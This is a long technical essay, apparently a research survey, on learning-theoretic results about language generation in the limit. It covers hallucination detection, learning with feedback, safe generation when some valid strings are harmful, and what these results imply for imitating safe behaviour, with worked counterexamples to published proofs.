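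Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different collection, in which the i-th candidate consists of the multiples of i. If the target is the even numbers, the set of all positive integers fits every example forever. They mistakenly state that no detector exists for this collection. A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far. If the target is the multiples of i, this divisor equals i once the adversary has shown i, so the collection is identifiable and, by their own theorem, a detector exists. A larger candidate that fits forever is a problem only if it has no tell-tale. Here the number 1 is a tell-tale for the set of all positive integers, so a learner can wait for 1 before guessing that set.

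### Why producing valid strings is easier than judging them

If at most one number is missing from each language in the collection, a learner that outputs t at step t eventually produces only valid outputs, although no detector works for this collection. The learner can move past the missing number without identifying it because it chooses its own outputs, whereas a detector has to judge a set it did not choose.

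Any detector can fail even when it only has to judge the learner's own future outputs. If the learner stopped learning at step 10, it would output 10, 11, 12 and so on. The adversary can show 1 to 9 and then play the skipping game from 10 upwards, so no detector is guaranteed to reach the right verdict on this set.

The difficulty comes from infinite sets. If G is finite and the detector knows all its members, it can declare a hallucination until they have all appeared as examples, which eventually happens if and only if G lies inside K. The same rule works for any single string, which the detector can treat as invalid until it appears. But at every step the rule misjudges infinitely many valid strings. A detector that judged all strings correctly from some step on would accept exactly the strings of K, which would amount to exact breadth.

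Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection. The detector in Karbasi and colleagues' proof declares a hallucination if G contains a string labelled "out" and otherwise accepts G. If G lies inside K, the detector never raises a false alarm. If G contains an invalid string, the adversary eventually labels it "out". A declared hallucination is certain, but the next label may overturn an acceptance.

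This detector does not use the positive examples or the list of candidates, so it would work for any collection, countable or not. It also does not generalize, since it catches an invalid string only after someone has labelled that string. A detector that uses the list can do better. In the collection where each language is missing at most one number, it can infer from the label "out" on 6 that every other number is valid.

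### When the learner can ask about the target

In the feedback model of Charikar and Pabbaraju, the learner may ask once per step whether a string of its choice belongs to K, and it receives a correct answer before producing its output. It cannot get this information from ordinary membership queries.

With unlimited questions, the learner can find out whether any string is in the target. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang use this to identify every countable collection. Their learner asks about the strings in a fixed order, one per step, and guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the examples and answers. If the target is the set without 6, seventh on the earlier list, the learner asks about 6 at step 6 and guesses correctly from step 7 on. In the labelled game, the adversary could delay the label of 6 for any number of steps. Here the learner chooses the order of the questions, so the step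 of its last error is bounded by a number that depends on the target but not on the order of the examples.

A learner can generate validly from a countable collection without asking questions, and can do so with a bound for each target. Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore ask when feedback makes a uniform bound possible. In one example, they divide the positive integers into blocks of growing size, such as {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each language consists of one block together with either all negative even integers or all negative odd integers. After the adversary has shown a whole block, two languages still fit, and they have no unseen string in common. Since the blocks can be arbitrarily large, no uniform bound exists without feedback. With feedback, the learner can ask whether −2 is in the target language, find out whether to output even or odd negative integers, and make no errors.

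Feedback does not always help in this way. Suppose each candidate language is the set of integers with one or two numbers removed. For any number of steps d, the adversary can keep the learner uncertain as follows.

1. Until step d, it answers "yes" to every question. If the string in question has not yet appeared, it shows that string as the next example, so the answer gives the learner nothing that the examples do not.
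2. At step d, it answers "no" if the learner asks about an unseen string. The target then lacks that string, but it may also lack any other unseen number.
3. Whatever the learner outputs at step d, some remaining candidate lacks it, and the adversary makes that candidate the target.

Charikar and Pabbaraju define a measure that is finite exactly when uniform generation with feedback is possible. It is the largest d for which the adversary, whatever questions the learner asks, can reach a step where the learner has seen at least d distinct examples and the remaining candidate languages share no unseen string. If the learner cannot ask questions, the same definition gives the closure dimension.

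### A fixed number of questions

Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang prove that if a learner can generate from a collection in the limit with a fixed maximum number of questions per run, however large, another learner can do so with none.

The second learner simulates the first. At every step, it restarts the simulation from the first example and answers the first learner's questions itself, with "yes" if the string is among the examples so far and "no" otherwise. Its "yes" answers are always correct. If a "no" is wrong, the adversary eventually shows the string, and the second learner answers "yes" in later simulations.

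A corrected answer can change which questions come later, so we must still show that the corrections end. If we write each "no" as 0 and each "yes" as 1, and fill up unused questions with zeros, the answers form a binary number with i digits. The first digit to change always goes from 0 to 1, so each correction makes the number larger, whatever happens to the later digits. With three questions, there can be at most seven corrections. After the last correction, all the answers are correct, and the simulation produces the same outputs as the original learner.

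This is consistent with the example with −2, where one question made a uniform bound possible. The simulated learner assumes that −2 is outside the target until −2 appears in the input. If the target contains the negative even integers, the learner keeps making errors for as long as the adversary withholds −2. Asking the question changes only how soon the errors end.

The proof does not depend on what the learner outputs, so the same simulation shows that a fixed number of questions does not help with identification, exact breadth or hallucination detection in the limit. One well-chosen negative example can help more. In the collection with at most one missing number, a learner can identify the target if it is guaranteed to see any missing number labelled "out". Even a thousand questions are not enough, because they may all be about other numbers.

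### What unlimited questions make possible

Unlimited questions allow generation from some uncountable collections that cannot be generated from without them. One such collection is the union of two families. Languages in the negative family contain all the negative integers, while those in the positive family contain only finitely many negative integers and all but finitely many positive ones. The learner outputs unseen negative integers and asks whether −1, −2, −3 and so on are in the target language. If an answer is "no", the target is in the positive family, and the learner switches to larger and larger positive integers. It can never safely stop asking, because after any number of "yes" answers the next negative integer may be missing.

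Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang prove more generally that a learner with unlimited questions can generate from any countable union of collections that each allow uniform generation. The learner works through the collections in order. For each one, it waits until it has enough examples to guarantee an infinite closure, then generates from that closure and asks about each string it outputs. If the answer is ever no, it moves to the next collection.

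Hanneke and colleagues showed that learners that output infinite sets can generate from a collection with feedback exactly when there is a countable list of infinite sets such that every language in the collection contains at least one of them as a subset. Mansouri and colleagues proved that this condition also allows a stable learner, whose output set eventually stops changing. The learner outputs the first set on the list, asks whether each of its members is in the target, and moves to the next set after a "no". Eventually the learner reaches a set that lies inside the target and stays there. The collection of all infinite sets of positive integers fails the condition, because for any countable list of infinite sets, one can build an infinite set that omits a member of each. This collection therefore cannot be generated even with unlimited questions.

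Without feedback, no stable learner is eventually valid on the collection of sets that are each missing at most one number. With feedback, a learner needs only two outputs, the even numbers and the odd numbers, because every set in the collection contains all the even numbers or all the odd ones. The learner starts by outputting the even numbers and asks whether 2, 4, 6 and so on are in the set. If it receives a "no", it switches to the odd numbers.

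A learner with feedback still cannot always know that it is right. Suppose the target is the set of all positive integers. After a hundred "yes" answers, the learner still cannot rule out that 202 is missing, and some such uncertainty remains after any finite number of answers. Mansouri and colleagues prove that a learner with feedback can certify its output for every target only if each language has a finite set of members and non-members that together guarantee infinitely many valid strings. In this example, the set of all positive integers has no non-members, and any finite set of its members guarantees only those members. Some collections that are identifiable even without feedback also fail this condition.

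### From the theorems to language models

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training, when developers adjust a model after its initial training on text, can supply the missing negative examples. Karbasi and colleagues likewise present their results as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

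The theorems support the idea that information about errors can achieve what correct examples alone cannot, but they do not show that human feedback provides enough of it. The positive results require every string to eventually receive a correct label, while developers collect finitely many judgements, often about which of two answers is better. Such a preference does not establish that either answer is true. Judgements can also be wrong, and a single wrong label can make both rules for labelled data fail. If a string of K is falsely labelled "out", the learner discards K forever, and if the string is also in G, the detector rejects G forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy labels and how many negative examples it needs.

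Judgements of a model's own answers also resemble questions about the target more than a complete list of labels. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang's simulation shows that if the number of judgements is bounded, they add nothing in the limit, even for exact breadth. The example with −2 better supports the analogy, since one answer there replaces an arbitrarily long wait. It suggests that limited feedback could speed up learning, though the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

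Karbasi and colleagues argue that detecting hallucinations should be harder in practice than in their theoretical model, which assumes clean data, unlimited computation and a sharp line between true and false statements. But a practical detector may also have information that the theoretical one lacks. The theoretical detector learns only which strings a language model can output, not how often it outputs them or what happens inside it. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 detection method that Karbasi and colleagues discuss, samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. The impossibility theorem does not settle how well such signals work, because the theoretical model does not include them.

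## Generating safely when some valid strings are harmful

So far, an output has been wrong only if it lies outside the target language K. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second kind of error, which is to output a string that belongs to K but is harmful. The paper is motivated by the safety of language models, which can give well-formed answers that hurt someone.

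### Two languages and two labels

The game uses two countable lists of infinite languages, one with the candidates for K and one with the candidates for a harmful language H. The adversary secretly picks one language from each list. At every step it shows a string labeled "valid" if it comes from K or "harmful" if it comes from H. Every string of K must eventually appear as valid, and every string of H must eventually appear as harmful. A string in both languages therefore appears with both labels, possibly many steps apart. From some step on, the learner must output only unseen strings from the safe language K \ H, the set of strings in K but not in H.

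Suppose K is the set of multiples of 3 and H is the set of even numbers. The safe language is then 3, 9, 15 and so on. The number 6 appears with both labels, while 4 appears only as harmful. The number 5 never appears, so the learner gets no label indicating that 5 is outside K.

If K is contained in H, no output is safe. If the safe language is finite, the adversary can show all of it and leave the learner with nothing new to produce. In both cases the learner must, from some step on, output a special stop symbol instead of a string. Anastasopoulos and colleagues treat this as part of safety because a learner with nothing safe to produce should not produce anything. They also define a relaxed version, in which the learner may output any string when the safe language is finite.

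### Why a valid example may turn out to be harmful

There are countably many ways to pair a candidate for K with a candidate for H, so one can list all the possible safe languages. Running Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm on this list would work if the adversary enumerated K \ H, but the adversary enumerates K. When 6 appears as valid, the learner knows that 6 is in K but not whether it is also in H.

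This breaks the proof that critical languages lead to correct outputs, which requires the right candidate to be consistent at every step. In the example, the right candidate is the set of odd multiples of 3. It does not contain 6, so once 6 has appeared as valid, a learner that discards inconsistent candidates discards it. The learner could restore it when 6 appears as harmful, but the adversary can show 12 as valid before that, then 18 before it labels 12 as harmful, and so on. The right candidate is then inconsistent at every later step.

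A "harmful" label establishes that a string is unsafe, but a string labeled "valid" may still be harmful. To be certain that it is safe, the learner has to infer from the list that no remaining candidate for H contains it.

### Naming the safe language

The harmful strings are negative examples for the safe language. A learner that also sees every negative example can identify every countable collection, but here strings outside both K and H never appear. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can identify the safe language in general, even if that language is among the candidates for K.

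In their example, K is the set of all integers. Every candidate for H contains 0 and the positive even numbers. One candidate also contains all the negative integers, and each of the others contains only those from −1 down to some −a, or none. The adversary shows every integer as valid, and at first labels only 0 and the positive even numbers as harmful. When the learner guesses that the safe language is the positive odd numbers and all the negative integers, the adversary labels −1 as harmful. It waits for the learner to remove −1 from its guess, then labels −2 as harmful, and continues in this way. If the learner ever stops responding, its guess stays wrong. If it always responds, H contains every negative integer, the safe language is the positive odd numbers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

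The adversary begins with 0, which no other candidate for K contains, so the learner can identify K from the first step. The difficulty comes entirely from H, whose largest candidate has no tell-tale. Safe generation is easy on the same lists because the positive odd numbers belong to every candidate for K and to no candidate for H, so a learner that outputs them never makes an error.

Incomplete negative information has a similarly limited effect in *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes safe generation as the opposite of its own task. In its model, a learner tries to produce valuable theorems, and a proof checker tells it whether a statement is formally correct. The checker rules out false statements but not true ones that are worthless. For candidates that share the same set of correct statements, exact breadth still requires Angluin's condition. If the learner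 may also output worthless theorems, the checker lets it cover every unseen valuable one without asserting anything false. A safe generator can't similarly output strings it is unable to classify, because they may be harmful.

### When enough safe strings always exist

Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a safe generator for the case in which every candidate for K contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. It chooses a small candidate for K and a large one for H. At each step, the learner does the following:

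1. Using the valid examples, it picks a candidate K′ as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, namely the last critical language among those it has considered.
2. Using the harmful examples, it picks the largest consistent candidate H′.
3. It outputs an unseen string that is in K′ but not in H′.

There may be no largest consistent candidate, because two candidates may each contain strings that the other lacks. But critical languages are nested, and the largest of them is the first consistent candidate on the list. The learner can therefore take H′ to be the first candidate on the second list that contains every harmful example. H′ may stay too large forever, but unlike an oversized K′, an oversized H′ is safe because it only makes the learner avoid more strings than necessary.

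The original proof shows that K′ lies inside K from some step on. The harmful examples eventually rule out every candidate before H that lacks a string of H. From then on, H′ is either H or an earlier candidate that contains H. Every string of K′ outside H′ is then safe, and by assumption there are infinitely many of them. The learner needs only membership queries, because it can find K′ by comparing finite parts of the languages, as in the original algorithm, and only has to check H′ against the examples.

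For instance, suppose the candidates for K are the arithmetic progressions, and the candidates for H are the squares, the cubes, the fourth powers and so on. Every progression contains infinitely many numbers outside each of these sets, because powers become rarer as numbers grow. The algorithm therefore works, even though the progressions are not identifiable. Now suppose K is 1, 4, 7, 10, … and H is the set of fourth powers. Every fourth power is a square, so the squares remain consistent forever, and the learner eventually avoids them all, including safe numbers such as 4, 25 and 49.

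In other cases the same caution leaves the learner with no string to generate. Let K be the even numbers, with no other candidate, and let the candidates for H be the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order. If H is the set of multiples of 4, then 2, 6, 10 and so on are safe. But every harmful example is also an even number, so the cautious learner excludes all the even numbers. A learner that assumes H is the multiples of 4 until an even number that is not a multiple of 4 appears as harmful succeeds on these lists. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude informally that a very broad class of possible harms can itself make the task intractable.

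Safe generation is also feasible if K and H have only finitely many strings in common. The paper mentions this without proof, but a proof follows directly from the original theorem. The adversary eventually shows all the common strings, and from then on any unseen string of K is safe. So a learner succeeds if it generates from K in the usual way and never outputs a string that has already appeared with either label. It does not need a list of candidates for H.

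### Identifying both languages

Without a guarantee of infinitely many safe strings, the learner must also determine when to stop. If both lists satisfy Angluin's condition, a learner that need not be computable eventually identifies both K and H, so it can tell whether the set of safe strings, K \ H, is infinite and respond correctly. Identifiability can therefore be insufficient only for learners that are computer programs.

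Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that it falls short, because no program can decide in general whether the difference between two infinite sets is empty. In their proof, the first set contains all the natural numbers. The second contains all of them if a given computation halts, and all of them except 0 if it doesn't. A program that could decide whether the difference is empty could also decide whether the computation halts, which is impossible in general.

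This example does not establish the conclusion about safe generation. The difference is either empty or contains only 0. The stop symbol is the correct output in both cases, so a learner that always outputs it succeeds. A single membership query about 0 would also reveal whether the computation halts, so no program could answer such queries for this set.

The conclusion is still correct, and a different example, not in the paper, proves it. In this example, K has one candidate, the set of positive integers, and H has one candidate, which the learner can examine only through membership queries and examples. The adversary makes up H during the game.

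- When the learner asks about a number that the adversary has not yet decided on, the adversary puts it into H.
- After every step, it also puts the smallest undecided number into H.
- Whenever the learner outputs the stop symbol, the adversary picks an undecided number and keeps it out of H permanently.

The safe language then contains exactly one number for each time the learner has output the stop symbol. If the learner stops infinitely often, the safe language is infinite, and every stop was an error. If it stops only finitely often, the safe language is finite, and the learner should have stopped permanently. Both lists are trivially identifiable because each has only one language, so the learner fails because it cannot determine from membership queries whether a set is infinite. One can also combine such examples, one for each program, into a single pair of identifiable lists on which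 every program fails.

### Knowing the differences without knowing the languages

Next, Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the learner an oracle that tells it whether the difference between two languages is empty, but no longer assume that the lists are identifiable. They prove that the oracle alone is not enough for safe generation either. Their proof uses lists with a particular property, which a simpler case can illustrate.

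Let K again be the positive integers, with no other candidate. The candidates for H are the set of all integers and, for every positive n, the set of all integers up to n. The adversary acts as if H ended at n until the learner outputs a number above n, then increases n by one. If the learner never outputs such a number for some n, H ends at that n and the learner misses infinitely many safe numbers. If it always does, H is the set of all integers, so nothing is safe and the learner has output a number infinitely often when it should have output the stop symbol. The oracle doesn't help because the list already shows how each candidate for H differs from K, and the learner still doesn't know which candidate is H.

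According to an unproved remark in the paper, a learner with identifiable lists and the oracle can generate safely. Whether this is true depends on which questions the oracle accepts. Once the learner knows K and H, the oracle can tell it whether K \ H is empty, but the learner must also stop when K \ H is finite and not empty. If the oracle accepts languages that are not on the lists, the learner can ask at step t whether any safe strings remain after removing the first t strings of the fixed listing from K. If K \ H is finite, then from some step on the answer is always "no". If it is infinite, the answer is always "yes", and the learner can search for an unseen safe string.

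If the oracle accepts only candidates, the remark is false. In the earlier game, where the adversary makes up H, the adversary can keep one number out of H from the start. K \ H is then never empty, so the oracle always gives the same answer and cannot help the learner decide when to stop.

### An impossibility that does not involve stopping

The last two impossibility arguments depend on the stop symbol. For example, in the game with the integers up to n, a learner for the relaxed version succeeds by always outputting a number larger than every harmful example. This raises the question of whether safe generation is hard only because the learner must recognize when nothing is safe.

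The following example, which is not from the paper, shows that it is hard even without this requirement. Let A, B and C be disjoint infinite sets, and let A≤n and B≤n be the first n elements of A and B.

- The candidates for K are A ∪ B and, for every n, A ∪ B≤n.
- The candidates for H are A ∪ C and, for every n, A≤n ∪ C.

Every string in A is valid whichever candidate is the target, so a learner that only has to generate from K can output unseen strings from A without error. Once H is added, the strings in A may be the only ones the learner can still output, or they may all be harmful.

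In stage n, the adversary acts as if K were A ∪ B≤n and H were A≤n ∪ C. It labels B≤n as valid and A≤n as harmful, then presents more strings of A as valid and more strings of C as harmful. Once all of B≤n has appeared, the only unseen safe strings are those of A beyond A≤n. As soon as the learner outputs one of these, the adversary moves to stage n + 1.

The table shows a possible run in which A is 1, 4, 7, …, B is 2, 5, 8, … and C is 3, 6, 9, …. The outputs are made up for illustration.

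| Stage | Strings of B shown as valid | Strings of A shown as harmful | Unseen safe strings if the stage never ended | Output that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | in A, from 4 up | 7 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 | in A, from 7 up | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 7 | in A, from 10 up | 13 |

If some stage never ends, the safe language is infinite, but from some point on the learner produces no unseen string from it. If every stage ends, the adversary has shown all of A and B as valid and all of A and C as harmful. K is then A ∪ B and H is A ∪ C, so only the strings of B are safe. Each stage ended when the learner produced a string of A, so the learner has produced harmful strings infinitely often.

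In both cases there are infinitely many safe strings, so the learner never needs the stop symbol, and the argument also applies to the relaxed version. It holds even for learners with unlimited computing power and complete information about how the candidates differ. Safe generation is therefore impossible for some countable collections, even when infinitely many safe strings exist, although ordinary generation is possible for every countable collection.

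For the relaxed version, such an example needs two lists that both violate Angluin's condition. The argument is again short if we ignore computability. If the candidates for K are identifiable, the learner eventually identifies K. It can then ignore every candidate for H that would leave only finitely many strings of K, and use the algorithm for infinite differences on the others. If the candidates for H are identifiable, the learner eventually identifies H and can delete the harmful strings from its valid examples. The remaining examples enumerate K \ H, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm applies. This second case includes simple, known harms such as "all strings containing the word bomb", which Anastasopoulos and colleagues mention.

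### Is safe generation as hard as identification?

The central claim of the paper is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. To prove it, Anastasopoulos and colleagues try to turn any safe generator into an identifier for an arbitrary collection. The identifier receives ordinary examples of K and works as follows at step t:

1. It keeps those of the first t candidates that contain all the examples.
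2. For each pair Lᵢ and Lⱼ of these candidates that it needs to compare, it sets up an artificial game with Lᵢ as the target and Lⱼ as the harmful language. It gives the safe generator t labelled strings and checks whether the output lies in Lᵢ but not in Lⱼ. If not, it concludes that Lᵢ lies inside Lⱼ.
3. It sorts the candidates so that smaller languages come before larger ones that contain them, and guesses the first.

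An identifier normally fails because it cannot tell K from a larger candidate. Sorting addresses this by putting K ahead of all larger candidates.

But the artificial games involve only languages already on the list, so a learner can find out from them at most which candidates contain which others. It can know all of this and still be unable to identify the target. For example, simple arithmetic determines whether one arithmetic progression contains another, yet the collection of arithmetic progressions is not identifiable.

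The identifier can fail even when every comparison is correct. Suppose its list contains the set of all integers, followed by the integers from 0 up, the integers from −1 up, and so on. The target is the set of all integers, and the adversary shows 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. At step 5, the identifier guesses the integers from −2 up, because this is the smallest candidate that contains all the examples. When −3 appears, it changes its guess to the integers from −3 up. From the second step on, every guess is wrong because it leaves out all the integers below some number.

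The proof does not account for this when it assumes that, by some step, the examples have ruled out every wrong candidate sorted before K. Each such candidate is eventually ruled out, but there may be infinitely many of them, so there may be no step by which all of them are gone. The same problem affects the argument about the safe generator. The proof assumes a step after which the generator's answers are correct for all pairs of candidates, but new pairs keep entering the comparison, and each may need a longer artificial game than the last.

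The proof therefore shows only that a safe generator can help compare known languages. The comparison is eventually correct for any fixed pair whose differences are empty or infinite. If the theorem is about a learner that can safely generate for every pair of lists, it is vacuously true, because no such learner exists.

One can also read the claim as a statement about a single collection: if a learner can safely generate when the collection serves as both lists, then the collection is identifiable. This is false for the relaxed version, which the published proof addresses. Take an infinite grid whose cells are the strings, and let the candidates be the whole grid and, for every column, the grid without that column. The whole grid has no tell-tale, so the collection is not identifiable. But a learner can still generate safely by outputting unseen cells from the leftmost column in which no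 cell has appeared as harmful. If H lacks a column, the learner eventually reaches that column and stays there, and its outputs are safe unless K lacks the same column. In that case, or if H is the whole grid, no string is safe and any output is allowed.

The preprint appears to have had no revision or published reply. *On Generation in Metric Spaces* (2026) describes the model in a sentence. Panigrahi and colleagues also cite the preprint, as do Kleinberg and colleagues in their paper on bounded memory. Li and Zhang, whose *GenLimitLib* project found errors in other papers on generation, do not cite it.

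With the stop symbol, the claim about a single collection is much closer to the truth, though it needs a different proof. Suppose the collection violates even the weak form of Angluin's condition. It contains a language L such that, for any finite set of examples from L, some smaller candidate contains them all but misses infinitely many strings of L. The adversary uses L as the target and starts with one of these smaller candidates as the harmful language H. Each time the learner outputs a safe string, the adversary labels the next string of L as harmful and changes H to a new candidate that contains all the harmful examples so far. If the learner always responds with a safe string, H is L itself in the limit, so no string is safe and the learner should have stopped.

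Conversely, if the weak form holds and we ignore computability, the learner can settle on a candidate that contains K and has only finitely many extra strings, and likewise for H. It can then use the difference between these two candidates to determine whether the safe language is infinite. If it is, the learner outputs unseen strings from further and further along in the difference, which eventually avoids all the extra strings. Otherwise, it outputs the stop symbol.

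When one collection serves as both lists, safe generation with the stop symbol is therefore possible exactly when generation with approximate breadth is, which is slightly easier than identification. For example, the collection of sets that contain all positive integers except at most one is not identifiable, but it allows safe generation. Any two of its languages differ in at most two numbers, so a learner that always outputs the stop symbol is correct.

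## What the results imply for imitating safe behaviour

An imitator of safe behaviour is in much the same position as a learner in the generation game. It sees a demonstrator act safely but never sees an action labelled unsafe, and it must eventually act without knowing exactly which actions are safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem holds for any countable set of items, so actions can take the place of strings. They do not discuss safe action, so the translation below is an inference from their theorem.

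### From strings to actions

| Generation | Imitation |
|---|---|
| String | Action, or response to a request |
| Target language | True safe set, which contains every safe action |
| Collection | List of candidate safe sets |
| Examples | Demonstrations |
| Invalid output | Unsafe action |
| Closure | Actions that every candidate still consistent with the demonstrations allows |

For every countable list of infinite candidate safe sets, there is an imitator that, after finitely many demonstrations, takes only safe actions that the demonstrator has not shown. It never has to work out which candidate is the true safe set. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

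- The true safe set is on the list.
- Every demonstration is safe, and the demonstrator eventually shows every safe action. Both halves can be weakened, since imitation still works if a vanishing share of demonstrations is unsafe or if the demonstrator leaves out many safe actions.
- The imitator may choose any safe action, however useless.
- The imitator may make errors up to some finite step, and nobody knows in advance when that step comes.

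The last condition matters more for actions than for strings, because an unsafe action may be irreversible, while an invalid string in the game has no consequences. For example, an imitator that crashes ten times and then drives safely forever would still meet the theorem's guarantee.

The game also forbids copying, which is the safest strategy. If the situation never changes, an imitator can repeat one demonstrated action forever and never make an error. Kleinberg and colleagues run into the same problem when they treat language generation as a case of learning from demonstrations. They solve it by counting each history of examples as a new situation, in which only strings outside that history are correct. An imitator in the real world needs new actions because it faces new situations.

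### Certain safety and eventual safety

The theorem's usefulness to an imitator depends on the list of candidate safe sets. Suppose the actions are speeds in km/h, restricted to fractions so that there are countably many, and each candidate set consists of all speeds below some limit. Once the demonstrator has driven at 50, every consistent candidate contains all speeds up to 50. The imitator can then drive at 30 or 49.5 knowing that this is safe, and if the demonstrator later drives at 80, the range known to be safe extends to 80. The imitator makes no errors after the first demonstration above 0.

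With this list of candidates, the imitator still cannot identify the limit. The set of speeds below 100 has no tell-tale, because a candidate with a slightly lower limit also contains any finite set of those speeds. The imitator can still be safe, and know that it is safe, almost from the start.

Now suppose a warehouse robot may move any crate with a green label, apart from a finite number that are dangerous. The crates are numbered, and the supply is endless. Nobody has listed the exceptions, so every finite set of possible exceptions gives a candidate. For any crate that the demonstrator has not moved, some candidate that fits all the demonstrations has that crate as its only exception. The robot therefore can't be certain that any new action is safe, however many demonstrations it sees. The noisy arithmetic progressions have the same property, although their exceptions add members to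 a rule instead of removing them.

The robot can nevertheless become safe eventually. It goes through the green crates in order and skips those that it or the demonstrator has already moved. If three crates are dangerous, it makes exactly three errors, one for each, and is safe from then on. But even after a million crates, it cannot tell whether the next one is dangerous. It could wait to see whether the demonstrator moves crate 17, but then moving crate 17 would no longer be a new action.

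The two lists differ in what one demonstration implies about other actions. Driving safely at 50 implies that driving at 30 is safe, but moving crate 16 safely implies nothing about crate 17. Mansouri and colleagues' distinction between valid outputs and outputs that a learner can certify as valid matters a great deal for safety because only certifiable actions protect against the first error.

A certified action is guaranteed to be safe only if the list includes the true set of safe actions. On a motorway, for example, driving very slowly is dangerous too. If the safe speeds run from 60 to 110 km/h and the demonstrator stays within them, every demonstration still fits a list that contains only upper limits. The imitator would then certify 20 km/h, and no safe demonstration could correct the mistake.

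### Responding to the situation at hand

So far the imitator could choose from the whole safe set, but in practice it must respond to its situation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model of prompted generation covers this case. At each step the adversary gives the learner a prompt and an example from the target, and the learner must output an unseen string of the target that begins with the prompt. For an imitator, the prompt describes the situation and the rest of the string is the action.

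Some prompts may have no valid continuation, so the adversary cannot be allowed to use any prompt it likes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a prompt robust if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of it. They prove that a single algorithm, using only membership queries, achieves prompted generation in the limit for every countable collection of languages, provided all the prompts are robust.

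The proof needs only one change to the original algorithm. The learner still searches the last candidate that looks critical, but it stops only at an unseen member that begins with the prompt. Robustness guarantees that such a member exists, so the search ends. As in the original proof, the output is valid from some step on.

This step does not depend on the prompt, so from then on the learner completes every robust prompt correctly, including prompts that begin none of the examples it has seen. Li and colleagues also define versions with prompts in their work on uniform and non-uniform generation. Those versions are weaker in this respect, because the learner has to succeed on a prompt only after it has seen enough examples with that prompt.

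An imitator would need the stronger guarantee, since it will meet situations that the demonstrator never faced. But that guarantee can take arbitrarily long to hold, even with only two candidate languages. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, both languages contain all strings that begin with a. One also contains the odd-length strings that begin with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. Without prompts, a learner needs no examples, because it can always output strings that begin with a. With the prompt b, no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary may have shown only strings that begin with a.

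The same example shows that the number of errors has no bound either. Suppose the adversary gives the prompt b a thousand times while showing only strings that begin with a. Each output has either odd or even length and is therefore wrong for one of the two candidates, so at least 500 of the thousand are wrong for the same candidate. If a stands for dry roads and b for icy ones, a thousand demonstrations on dry roads do not help the imitator on ice. The theorem guarantees only that the errors end after the demonstrator has driven on ice.

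Robustness is a strong assumption for safe behaviour, because it requires every candidate safe set to contain infinitely many safe actions for every situation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider the much weaker assumption that each prompt is non-trivial, meaning that the target contains at least one unseen continuation of it. Other candidates may contain none, so a learner that searches one of them for a continuation may never stop.

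Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by giving the learner more power. It can ask whether a candidate lies inside a given regular language, and use the answers to work out which candidates contain an unseen continuation of the prompt. It then uses the last critical language among those candidates, which always include the target, so the earlier proof still works. For context-free languages, an ordinary program can answer these questions without outside help. They leave open what is possible in general for a learner that has only membership queries and receives non-trivial prompts. Neither version of the model covers situations in which no action is safe.

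### When safe behaviour is useless

If refusing is always safe, prompted generation becomes trivial. Suppose every candidate accepts "I cannot help with that", in endless variations, as a response to every request. An imitator that always refuses then gives valid responses from the first step, without seeing any demonstrations. Each new request followed by a refusal is a new string, so the rule against repeating examples does not prevent this. Since generation does not require breadth, the imitator may leave out every helpful response.

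One could instead count a refusal as invalid whenever a helpful and safe response exists. Validity then includes usefulness, but each candidate must also specify when refusing is right, and the imitator must be able to learn this from the demonstrations.

An imitator can also gradually become less useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps moving to smaller candidate languages. They compare this to people joining a new community, who at first say things the community does not accept, then roughly match its way of speaking, and over the years become more conservative. An imitator that worked this way would act safely but use less and less of the behaviour it is allowed. Kleinberg and Wei's learner avoids this over a whole run by covering half of the target, but it does not guarantee that coverage in any particular situation.

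The warehouse robot must either never move a new crate or eventually move the three dangerous ones. Using the demonstrations more cleverly would not change this, because they contain no information about the remaining crates.

Robotics researchers face a practical form of the same problem. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and acts on camera images. The method uses the demonstrations to construct a region where the robot's perception is reliable, and a recovery controller keeps the robot inside it. Experiments in simulation and with a real robot arm support the method. But it assumes that the demonstrations cover the relevant regions well enough, and the controller can be too conservative in confined spaces.

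### Learning from correct answers

Research on imitation learning offers a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the number of errors. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that receives a question, answers it, and then sees one correct answer out of possibly millions. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It has a list of candidate rules, each of which specifies the correct answers to every question. They call an answer correct only if it deserves full credit, which would exclude an evasive reply.

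Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. This works well if the demonstrator chooses among correct answers in one of a small number of known ways. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail if we assume only that the rule for correctness is on a short list.

In the first example, the possible answers are 0 and 1. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the permissive rule both are. If the strict rule is true, every demonstration is 0, which also fits the permissive rule. A maximum-likelihood learner may therefore adopt the permissive rule and answer 1 to every new question. More data does not help if most questions are new. Always answering 0 would be correct under both rules. The learner fails through the same over-generalization that prevents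 identification, because safe demonstrations never refute a rule that permits too much.

Preferring strict rules can fail as well. Joshi and colleagues consider a learner that assumes the demonstrator picks every correct answer equally often. Suppose one rule accepts 100 answers to a question, the true rule accepts 101, and the two share only one answer. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, maximum likelihood favours the smaller set, because the answer has a probability of 1/100 under that rule and 1/101 under the true one. The learner then picks at random from the smaller set and is right only 1% of the time.

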